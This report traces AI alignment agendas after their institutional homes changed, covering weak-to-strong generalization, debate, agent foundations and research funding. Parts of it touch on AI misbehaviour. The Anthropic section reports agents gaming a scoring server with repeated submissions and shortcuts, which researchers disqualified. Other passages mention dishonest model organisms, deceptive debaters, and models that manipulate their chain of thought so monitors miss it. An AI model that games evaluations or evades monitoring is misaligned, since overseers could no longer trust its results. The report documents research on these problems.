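In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the remaining alignment work. To trust such a researcher, the team would need a way to train it on tasks people can't evaluate, tests for hidden problems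 in its behavior and internals, and a trial of the whole process on models trained to be misaligned.

The agenda was well suited to a frontier lab. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and argued that researchers could study much of it on existing models. It also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

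*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, so it might have meant 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, when Sutskever withdrew, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

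When both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that Kahn summarizes as much more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop". This comes close to stating the lab filter, but the team's best-known project would have passed that filter.

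### A weak teacher and a strong student

That project simulated a situation that did not yet exist, in which people supervise AI more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor to train a large one. Collin Burns had earlier led the Berkeley work on finding truth in a model's internal activity, and the new project started from the same hope that a capable model already represents the right answer somewhere.

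The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes, and its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels and measure its accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with a perfect teacher.

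The main result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 81%. The student has gained 21 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.7. A student that repeated all of its teacher's mistakes would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. PGR becomes unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 63%, a one-point change in the student's score would change PGR by about 0.33.

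A student model can outperform its teacher because it doesn't have to learn the task from the teacher's labels. A large model that can already write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to indicate which of the model's existing capabilities the trainers want. But the student may instead learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. To discourage that, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they differ from the teacher's.

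They tested this on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks, and nearly 80% with the added confidence term. Results were much worse on reward modeling. This is a serious weakness because labs use reward models to help align their assistants, while the language datasets were mostly familiar benchmarks. No method worked consistently in all three settings.

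Burns and colleagues acknowledged two differences between their setup and the real problem. First, a superhuman model may have learned a lot about how people judge things, so it could imitate a human supervisor more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model, which is the human simulator problem from ELK. Second, GPT-4 had read large amounts of human writing on tasks like these, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge would not have appeared in the training text in that way. The ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability.

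The design is attractive to a lab, though, because it works with any pair of models and any task that has a score. It also needs no human subjects, so results come quickly. Burns and colleagues noted that a successful method would be useful immediately because it would let a company align models with less careful supervision. They published their code, and OpenAI invited other machine-learning researchers to improve the method and make the comparison with superhuman AI more realistic.

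### From OpenAI to Anthropic

By August 2024, at least five of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI. Goldman names Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and the team's two leaders. Leike became head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), a new study of the same problem, has five authors, including Leike and Kirchner.

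This time the researchers gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned a PGR score for any predictions it submitted. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. On the task of choosing the better of two chat replies, two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

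One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example from the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own prediction. It uses these estimates to correct the labels, trains the student on them, and then uses the student's answers to improve the estimates. Much of this would be familiar to a statistician. Other methods were stranger, and several worked in directions that the human authors had expected to fail.

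The 0.97 score should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them select methods that happened to suit that test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Another solved a coding task by running the code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Transfer to other tasks is therefore a better test. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding without changes to its design, but the second best reduced performance on coding.

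Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's opinions well enough, since they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies. Even so, this was the test closest to the lab's real work, and the method's score of 0.78 on small models was a poor guide to the result.

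The study is a continuation, since two of the original authors worked on it. Its purpose is also close to Superalignment's, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. But the Anthropic group chose weak-to-strong training partly because it has a single objective score, and in that respect the problem served as a test bed for automation. Their next study shows that automation mattered more, because it kept the automated researcher and dropped the weak teacher. Anthropic presented it in August 2026 as an extension of the earlier idea, but Claude now trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's technical report, these failures are easier to measure than scalable oversight or ELK.

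The agenda is harder to find at OpenAI, where the *Shallow review* says Superalignment has no named successor. Two of the 2023 authors have since led related projects. Bowen Baker's group studied how to detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Manas Joglekar's group trained models to confess when they had broken their instructions. Both projects are about supervising capable systems, but neither examines what a strong model learns from a weak one's labels. OpenAI's staff may still use the technique internally.

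### Cheap enough for everyone else

Researchers outside the two companies began working on weak-to-strong generalization while Superalignment still existed or soon after it ended. They needed only the published code and two open-weight models, so OpenAI's withdrawal made little practical difference to them. In 2024, Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju of Stanford and Kirankumar Shiragur of Microsoft Research developed a theory of weak-to-strong generalization. In the setting they studied, how much the student outperforms its teacher depends on how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels after training, so a student able to match every label would gain nothing.

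*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) applied the setup to problems that need several steps of reasoning, where a student can easily pick up bad arguments along with wrong answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the teacher, a larger student trained on all of the teacher's solutions got 42.4% of test questions right. Training on a subset chosen without an answer key raised that to 53.7%, close to the 54.2% reached when the subset was chosen using the correct final answers. With a Gemma teacher, the gap between the two selection methods was larger, 42.9% against 46.4%.

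Seven months later, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. This can happen if the two models have different knowledge. Across 12 pairs of open models and 15 language tasks, they examined how similar the two models were before training and how much the student gained. Their results suggest that complementary knowledge accounts for an important part of the gain. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. This counts against the original hope, because a future supervisor and student might have less to teach each other.

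The approach was still in use in late 2025, when *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeated the three training steps and the PGR formula from 2023 and proposed using the weak teacher only where the student needs it. Some of this work is uptake, especially the studies of whether oversight will hold as models improve. Much of it could equally be classed as part of the older research on learning from unreliable labels, which Burns and colleagues also drew on. For the year to November 2025, the *Shallow review* lists only four outputs on weak-to-strong generalization and estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on it full time.

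### Debate and the career of Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), five years before weak-to-strong generalization. They drew on complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve or check. In principle, a judge can settle a much larger class of questions by listening to two perfect debaters than by checking a short proof. Each debater can challenge the other's weakest step, so the judge only has to follow one line of the argument to its end.

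Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the three tested a simpler game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater's pixels necessarily fit together, while the liar had to find misleading pixels in an image of a different digit. The judge was much more accurate with the debaters' pixels than with randomly chosen ones.

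For the next experiments, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had human debaters argue over the answers to physics problems before judges who did not know the answers. The group found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, but eventually found one they couldn't block. As Irving described it to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater can only say that something must be wrong. The dishonest one replies that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out, and the judge can't tell who is right.

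This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it applies to more than debate. Any method that asks an AI to explain its work can fail if the AI is better at supporting a claim than at finding the evidence against it. Irving says no good solution exists. The problem is especially awkward for the 2018 theory, which assumed perfect debaters, because real debaters may be far better than the judge and still unable to find the flaw.

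By 2024, language models were good enough to debate in text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues from universities, Anthropic and other organizations, tested debate on questions about long stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, using quotations that a program checked against the text. The judge, either a weaker model or a person, could not read the story. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge.

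| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 pixels shown (2018) | Image classifier | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Digits, 6 pixels shown (2018) | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Questions about stories (2024) | Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Questions about stories (2024) | People | 60% | 88% |

In all four comparisons, the debaters have information that the judge lacks. That makes debate look good, since even an imperfect witness is useful to someone who has not seen the evidence. But a superhuman AI's main advantage might be better reasoning from facts that everyone has.

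Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that case the same year in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Their tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about a text hidden from the judge. They compared debate with a judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. Debate also did better than a judge working alone when the text was hidden, but results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information. The researchers did not train the models to debate, so the experiment could not show whether training would make the honest side stronger or the dishonest side more deceptive.

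Irving, by then at UK AISI, worked on the theory with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and others. In their prover-estimator debate (2025), one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other gives a probability for each. The second AI can express doubt about an argument without locating its mistake, which Barnes's honest debaters had been unable to do effectively. Irving and his coauthors proved that the game rewards honesty under certain assumptions. One is that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unknown whether the arguments that matter in practice are stable, which helps explain why Irving still regards the problem as open.

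Theoretical work on debate has largely followed Irving from OpenAI to DeepMind, AISI and finally Resolution, but the experiments have not, since he was not an author of either 2024 paper. The *Shallow review* lists Google as a funder of debate and names Rohin Shah and Brown-Cohen of DeepMind among the people working on it. It therefore seems fair to say that DeepMind has adopted debate as a research topic. The review lists no comparable program at OpenAI, where debate began.

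Irving told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. To train commercial models, labs seem to use a simpler relative of debate in which models judge other models' answers. Irving believes this has been common since the first reasoning models, but he was outside the labs in that period and isn't certain. If he is right, the labs have adopted the easier part of debate, AI feedback, without the opposing model that was meant to keep that feedback reliable.

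### What lab publications cover

Two surveys give a rough idea of how lab research is spread across topics. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams mapped the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They identified three topics that had few or no papers and for which they did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much. The first was safety in systems of many interacting AIs. The second was safety by design, which means building AI to be safe from the outset instead of correcting it afterwards. The third was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

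The forecast looks doubtful for model organisms. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a comparison of lie detectors on what they called a diverse suite of dishonest models. Such models give a lab a known failure on which to test its detection methods, a use the Superalignment plan had described in 2023. These tests run on existing systems and give a clear score. A topic that lacks papers may therefore be only a year or two from being practical.

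The newer survey, the *Shallow review*, lists 37 different outputs under OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for the year to November 2025. Judging by their titles, about ten concern interpretability, and about a dozen test models for misbehavior or test ways of monitoring it. Most of the others are training methods, safeguards and policy statements. None is about debate, weak-to-strong generalization, agent foundations or singular learning theory. The lists are selective, though, and DeepMind's omits the work on prover-estimator debate, which the review puts under another heading even though Brown-Cohen works at DeepMind.

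Published work may also be a poor sample of what labs do. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the company's alignment team recalls finding more safety research there than expected, much of it without a suitable outlet, often because it was too short or informal for the main company blog. The new blog's first post, OpenAI's *Hello World*, invites ideas that are too early or too narrow for a full paper. Counts of lab papers from before such outlets existed probably miss much small experimental work. They are less likely to miss a large theory program, since theorists would have had ordinary reasons to publish and recruit.

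### Too few bets

The founders of Resolution, where Irving now works, complain mainly about the lack of theory. They think the labs' safety teams are concentrated on a handful of approaches, few of which involve any. They considered joining a lab but did not, partly because researchers hired to pursue something different may find it hard to resist urgent work on current systems. Another reason is that they may find only obstacles to alignment, and they think it would be easier to speak out about those from outside a lab.

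They base their argument on a suspicion that good behavior may stop carrying over once AI exceeds human ability. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also taught it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving makes a similar point about the board game Go. A program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A superhuman AI trained to satisfy human judges could likewise learn tricks that fool them.

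Irving's interviewer objected that more capable models may generalize better than Sparrow did. Irving accepts this is possible but thinks the labs rely on it too heavily. In Irving's view, the labs study future AI by training models as close to it as they can, but all of those models still come before the change that matters. Theory and small experiments designed around a predicted obstacle are other ways to study future AI.

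OpenAI's chief scientist accepts much of this. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. But Pachocki thinks such a theory is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, labs have to rely on checking what their training has produced, and that ability is arguably more important at present than the training methods. Pachocki adds that the concrete progress so far has come from working closely with advances in AI generally. Learning from human feedback made early assistants possible, and reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible.

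Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) makes a related case. It assumes that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. If that is right, labs can find problems in one generation of models and correct them before the next. Irving expects something closer to a sudden change when models reach human level. The dispute depends on this question, which no experiment on today's models can settle directly.

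Wen and colleagues at Anthropic say that they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that every hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones. They hope to give the well-specified work to AI so that people can do the rest. The plan is reasonable, but it broadens a lab's research only if managers spend the saved time on those vaguer, riskier problems. The August 2026 study applied automation to more problems that had benchmarks.

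There is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's main method of checking a model, reading its chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. According to Pachocki, newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, can do more without writing it out, and mix it with conversations and tool use that the company has to supervise. A lab that relies on this method needs alternatives, and would benefit from an account of when the method will fail. However, an experiment exposed debate's most serious flaw. Irving says that the obfuscated arguments problem first appeared with Barnes's human debaters, and that writing down a theoretical model of it was easy afterwards. Resolution also admits that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet changed how labs train their largest models, and it expects to prove guarantees only for simplified versions of the training process, not for neural networks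 themselves.

The criticism that labs make too few bets is weaker than the criticism that they do too little theory. The *Shallow review* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone, working on subjects from interpretability and control to the character of its models. DeepMind has a working group on causal incentives, a fairly mathematical subject. These are different bets by most standards, but nearly all of them rely on evidence from existing models, and they could fail together if that evidence is misleading.

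Automation could change the balance, because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge whether an experiment was worth running. Irving expects this to make theory require fewer resources, and says that labs that used to dismiss theory now say they want it, though they still do hardly any. For now, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project funds some theoretical work at other institutions.

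## Independent researchers on small grants

Frontier labs had little reason to hire the agent foundations researchers who left MIRI in June 2024, because theorems about idealized agents do not produce a score for any current model. Several of these researchers kept working on their own questions independently for about two years and published new mathematics. Few outsiders joined the work, and even a well-known member of the team needed months to find a salary.

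### Why MIRI parted with the team

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI. Early in 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, so they turned to promoting an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism about agent foundations is consistent with that view, and when they moved on to other priorities, the team lost the people who had argued for it.

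MIRI considered keeping the researchers by redirecting them to other work or by offering them fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts donations for an independent group and handles its accounts while the group runs its own research. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with a group called AI Impacts. MIRI's leaders decided that parting ways made more sense, but did not explain why they rejected sponsorship.

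Some readers were puzzled by the split, because a halt to AI development helps only if somebody uses the extra time, which gives a group campaigning for one a reason to keep theorists at work. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that it was still good that the research existed. Other readers welcomed the split because the researchers could now approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics. That would have worked better if a new organization had been ready to employ them. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but it received relatively little and the researchers kept applying separately.

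### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI full time since 2017, kept working on the tiling problem. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for volunteers in late 2024, explains the problem using an agent that can modify itself or build a successor. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have them will never make a modification that changes them. The successor must keep the properties that matter for safety but may differ in every other way.

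Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply under a rule that chlorine must stay below a certain level, and it can write a new version of itself that forecasts demand better. If the rule gets in the way of its other goals, it may leave the rule out of the new version. The engineers would then be working against their own system, and could keep the rule in place only by never giving the system a chance to drop it.

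An AI that wants to keep the rule has a different problem. The new version is worth building because it will think of things the old one would not, so the old one can't check its decisions in advance. It has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as its goals and how it makes decisions. Demski compares this to trusting a chess program to win although we can't predict its moves. Researchers call this Vingean trust, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski thinks the problem matters to safety mainly because people deciding whether to rely on a very capable AI are in the same position as the old version. Solving it may also help with the shutdown problem, since an AI that can justifiably trust people has less reason to interfere with their decisions.

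The first mathematical versions of the problem used agents that act only on proofs. The water-supply AI adds chlorine only after proving that doing so is safe, and its successor follows the same policy with the same axioms. The old version can easily establish that the successor will act only on a proof, but it must also establish that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out, even though both versions use the same axioms. A consistent formal system that can do arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

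The reason is a self-referential sentence. Let φ be any claim, such as "doubling the chlorine is safe", and suppose the system includes the principle that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ". L can then be proved within the system. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of φ. By the principle, φ is true. This shows that if L is provable, then φ, which is L itself. Since L is now proved, φ follows. An agent that trusted its own proofs in general could therefore prove that anything was safe.

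One repair is to give each agent stronger axioms than its successor, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation can then prove less than the last, and after finitely many generations an agent can no longer justify trusting a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in 2013, but these had strange side effects. One requires the agent to believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other.

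Demski has lost interest in the version based on proofs, and now looks for conditions under which an agent would not expect to gain by rewriting itself. Using probabilities also causes problems with self-reference. Researchers at MIRI had found a way for an agent to assign probabilities to the behavior of agents like itself, but it relied on computations that can look ahead to the result of any computation, including their own. Trust is easy for an agent with that power, but no real machine is likely to have it. A more realistic agent is uncertain about the results of calculations it has not had time to finish. Logical induction, a MIRI framework developed mainly by Scott Garrabrant, assigns probabilities to such results, and Demski hopes to base a tiling theorem on it.

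The theorem that Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved in their paper on trust still falls short of this. It concerns an updateless agent, which decides in advance how it would respond to each possible observation. For any observation o and any self-modifying action m, the theorem states:

E[u | π(o) = m] ≤ max E[u | π(o) = a]

Here u is the agent's utility, π(o) is the action it takes after observing o, and the maximum is over all actions a that leave the agent unchanged. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But the proof assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent has little need for a successor to think on its behalf, so the theorem leaves the hardest part of the problem open.

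### The search for a salary

Demski began losing research time before the team left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written a little over a month after the departure, Demski recalls losing much of the first half of 2024 to the discussions that led to MIRI's decision, and then more time to grant applications and job hunting. With no funding yet, Demski opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay a monthly subscription. Taking money from people who already valued the work seemed preferable to justifying it repeatedly in applications.

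Demski's later funding proposal on Manifund, where donors can pay for individual projects, has the same title as the paper, *Understanding Trust*. Demski asked for $144,000 for a year. Demski expected to be able to earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and charged 60% of that, or $124,800 for full-time work, plus $19,200 for health insurance for two people. With some compromises, $100,000 would have been enough.

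| Source | Money | Position when Demski wrote the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $10,000 | Paid as an early "speculation" grant; the fund then rejected the full application |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None | No definite answer, months after Demski applied |
| Patreon | About $2,000 a month | Continuing |
| Private donor | $100,000 | Expected |

Patreon covered about a sixth of the budget. The highest subscription was at first $50 a month, so Demski would have needed 240 people paying it to raise the full amount. A private donor solved the problem, but Demski and the donor spent about six months, and paid some lawyers, working out how to transfer the money before sending it through Manifund. A fiscal sponsor would normally have handled the transfer.

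According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, by January 2026 Demski had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for money for 2027. This was fairly comfortable for an independent researcher. The sum in the proposal was close to the top of the Long-Term Future Fund's usual range. Demski also promised to return part of the money if hired elsewhere during the year, so a donor was paying for Demski's time and had no claim on any particular result.

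Most applicants have much less to show a funder than Demski, who had a doctorate, 12 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 posts on the forum LessWrong, many of them widely read. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an older account, describes one person's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano paid for nine months of that work between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer, who had settled on $5,000 a month as a reasonable income, then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund, and both said no. According to the writer, the results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and nobody with influence over the fund managers knew the writer well enough to recommend further support. Independents who last for years are therefore a selected group, and the former MIRI researchers' record probably overstates what a typical grant to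 an individual would produce.

### What the former MIRI researchers published

Garrabrant's main publication in the period was *Factored space models* (2024), written with several co-authors. It deals with causality when some variables summarize others, as the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules, and it builds on Garrabrant's earlier work on "finite factored sets". It came out in December, five months after the team left MIRI, so much of the research was probably done there.

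In 2025, Demski followed the first paper on trust with a second, *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. In the second, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to a physical machine's situation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has attracted more attention. It is a mathematical account of what makes a good set of concepts. Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts it with compression, which makes a description as short as possible. A compressed file is usually unreadable until someone unpacks all of it, whereas a condensed description lets people find the answer to a particular question without retrieving much else.

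Demski asks the reader to imagine an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The cost is the total length of what the clerk fetches. Suppose that visitors ask about fluid mechanics, population dynamics or both. Each subject needs 20 pages of its own, and both need the same 10 pages on differential equations. (The page counts are invented.)

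| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 30-page notebook for each subject | 30 | 60 |
| A single 50-page notebook | 50 | 50 |
| A 10-page notebook on equations and a 20-page one for each subject | 30 | 50 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for any question the visitor asks. It also gives differential equations their own notebook. In this theory, a concept is much like such a notebook, a packet of information that several questions share.

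The full theory replaces pages with entropy, a measure of expected information. For any group of questions, the amount one has to read can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that limit for every group. Eisenstat proved that two approximately efficient condensations of the same data must contain approximately equivalent variables. Two people who organized the data well, or a person and an AI, could then translate between their concepts. This is relevant to ontology identification, the part of ARC's original problem that most academic work on ELK had set aside. By early 2026, Demski had come to see condensation as the main reason to hope that researchers could define agency, alignment and corrigibility in terms that still apply when an AI's concepts change.

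The conditions are demanding, however. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat works through an example where the hidden variables are the biases of dice and the data are sums of rolls, then asks for less artificial ones. Pictures are harder to handle. One variable might describe the rough shape of a tree and another the shape of a branch, but a strict version of the theory works well only if the tree is much larger than the branch. Eisenstat suggests several ways to relax the definition and invites anyone making a serious attempt to get in touch.

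### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has also lasted for years outside the large organizations. Its aim is a mathematical theory of learning agents, with guarantees about how well they will perform. These guarantees usually depend on the true environment being among the possibilities the agent considers. That is unrealistic in the real world, which contains the agent and is far more complicated than it is.

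Kosoy's answer, developed with Alexander Appel, is infra-Bayesianism. The agent works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value across the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 7 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. An agent that settled on 20% would leave the umbrella behind, for an expected value of 8. Kosoy's agent would take the umbrella, because the expected value of leaving it falls to 4 if the chance of rain is 60%. The worst-case guarantee holds for every environment that fits in the set, including ones that the agent could never describe in full.

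Kosoy has worked through small nonprofits, first as a research associate of MIRI and later at ALTER, an Israeli organization. This arrangement can let a researcher direct the agenda while someone else handles donors and accounts, much as fiscal sponsorship would have done for Demski and the others.

### What independence allows and what it costs

Demski's proposal shows how loose the terms can be. Demski estimates a 75% chance of spending at least 60% of the year on tiling, and warns that priorities might shift to other AI safety work. Lab managers and most university grant panels would be unlikely to accept that. Independence also let Demski work in the open. Some of MIRI's research was secret, which had left Demski feeling somewhat burned out and unsure how the results would do any good. Demski also thinks secrecy slows research by cutting off feedback.

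Demski had no publication quota, so he could spend November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing residency, finishing a post every day on ideas that had gone years without being written up. Few of those posts would count for much in an academic career.

Some of the difficulties of working independently are small and practical. Demski's office took up half of a bedroom, and the proposal suggests that a separate one might improve productivity a good deal. Demski also recorded a series of talks on tiling in spring 2025 but found them hard to edit, and had posted only two by the following January. An organization with even one operations employee could have dealt with both problems.

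Lack of computing power matters less in this kind of mathematics than in testing ideas on language models, which helps explain why the mathematics can continue on small grants. Demski had some ideas he wanted to test this way, and by January 2026 he had found someone interested in trying the experiments.

Colleagues are harder to replace. In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody still working on tiling with him, not even the people who had worked on it before, and blamed this partly on forecasts that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. Demski admits that progress has been slow and that research this abstract often has no application for decades. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces that Resolution has hired Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, but agrees that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

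### Do independents take up other people's work?

The record mostly supports the view that independents continue their own agendas. Demski has clearly continued his work on trust, with two papers on the same question and more than one year of funding. Garrabrant and Eisenstat also built on their own earlier interests. Independents tend to develop separate theories even where their subjects overlap. Condensation has much the same purpose as John Wentworth's "natural latents", but Eisenstat wrote a new formalism. Demski thinks Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism could help show when an agent that deliberately avoids extreme optimization would build successors with the same restraint, which is a reason to use ideas from her agenda but not to join it.

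This is to be expected, because funders who back individuals have to judge them on their past work, which is nearly always on their own questions. A newcomer to tiling would also have started at a disadvantage, because many of the results were unpublished and Demski was one of the few people who knew them.

Condensation provides several exceptions. A reader who came across Eisenstat's paper wrote *Elementary Condensation* to explain it to others, which is useful but not yet research on the question. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang went further and proved how condensations and natural latents are related. Another researcher then tried to answer a question from Eisenstat's list, about how the stricter definition of condensation relates to the scores. Demski has also moved in this direction with a second post, *Condensation and Relevance*, which grew out of conversations with Eisenstat. But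 Demski and Eisenstat had been colleagues for years, so this is weak evidence that independents adopt the work of strangers.

For tiling, the best candidate is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which seems to be an outside attempt to remove the assumption that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Its agent instead learns the value of its options from experience. The document proves that an error in the agent's estimate of its own future choice adds to the final error without growing, and that the average error shrinks to zero under certain conditions. One condition is that the probabilities of the agent's choices in different situations are independent, and the document proposes two ways to do without it. It counts as work on the original question because it addresses the central weakness of the 2025 theorem, but a single document doesn't meet the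 test of lasting work.

Most of the newcomers arrived through a program that connected them with someone who already knew the subject. Hsia and Rapoport were among the four people Demski mentored, without pay, at AI Safety Camp in early 2025, and they helped improve a paper Demski had drafted the year before. Gillen and Chiang wrote their comparison at a research residency, and Chiang later mentored the researcher who took up Eisenstat's question. Demski later mentored at MATS, whose profile page, *Abram Demski*, lists AFFINE as Demski's affiliation.

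## Fellowship scholars and their mentors

Fellowships can bring several newcomers at once to an agenda that has lost its host, as AI Safety Camp did for Demski's work on trust. But the newcomers need a supervisor, usually someone who already believes in the agenda. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of how much a supervisor's belief matters, because a mentor with dozens of scholars publicly lost enthusiasm for them in 2025 while other groups kept working on them.

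### How an agenda gets a stream

MATS, where Demski became a mentor, is a full-time research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Applicants choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then apply to particular streams within them. Mentors interview and rank the applicants to their own streams, and MATS makes offers by matching these rankings with the applicants' own. Scholars in the winter 2027 cohort receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food, so they don't have to search for money, which took up much of Demski's time after MIRI.

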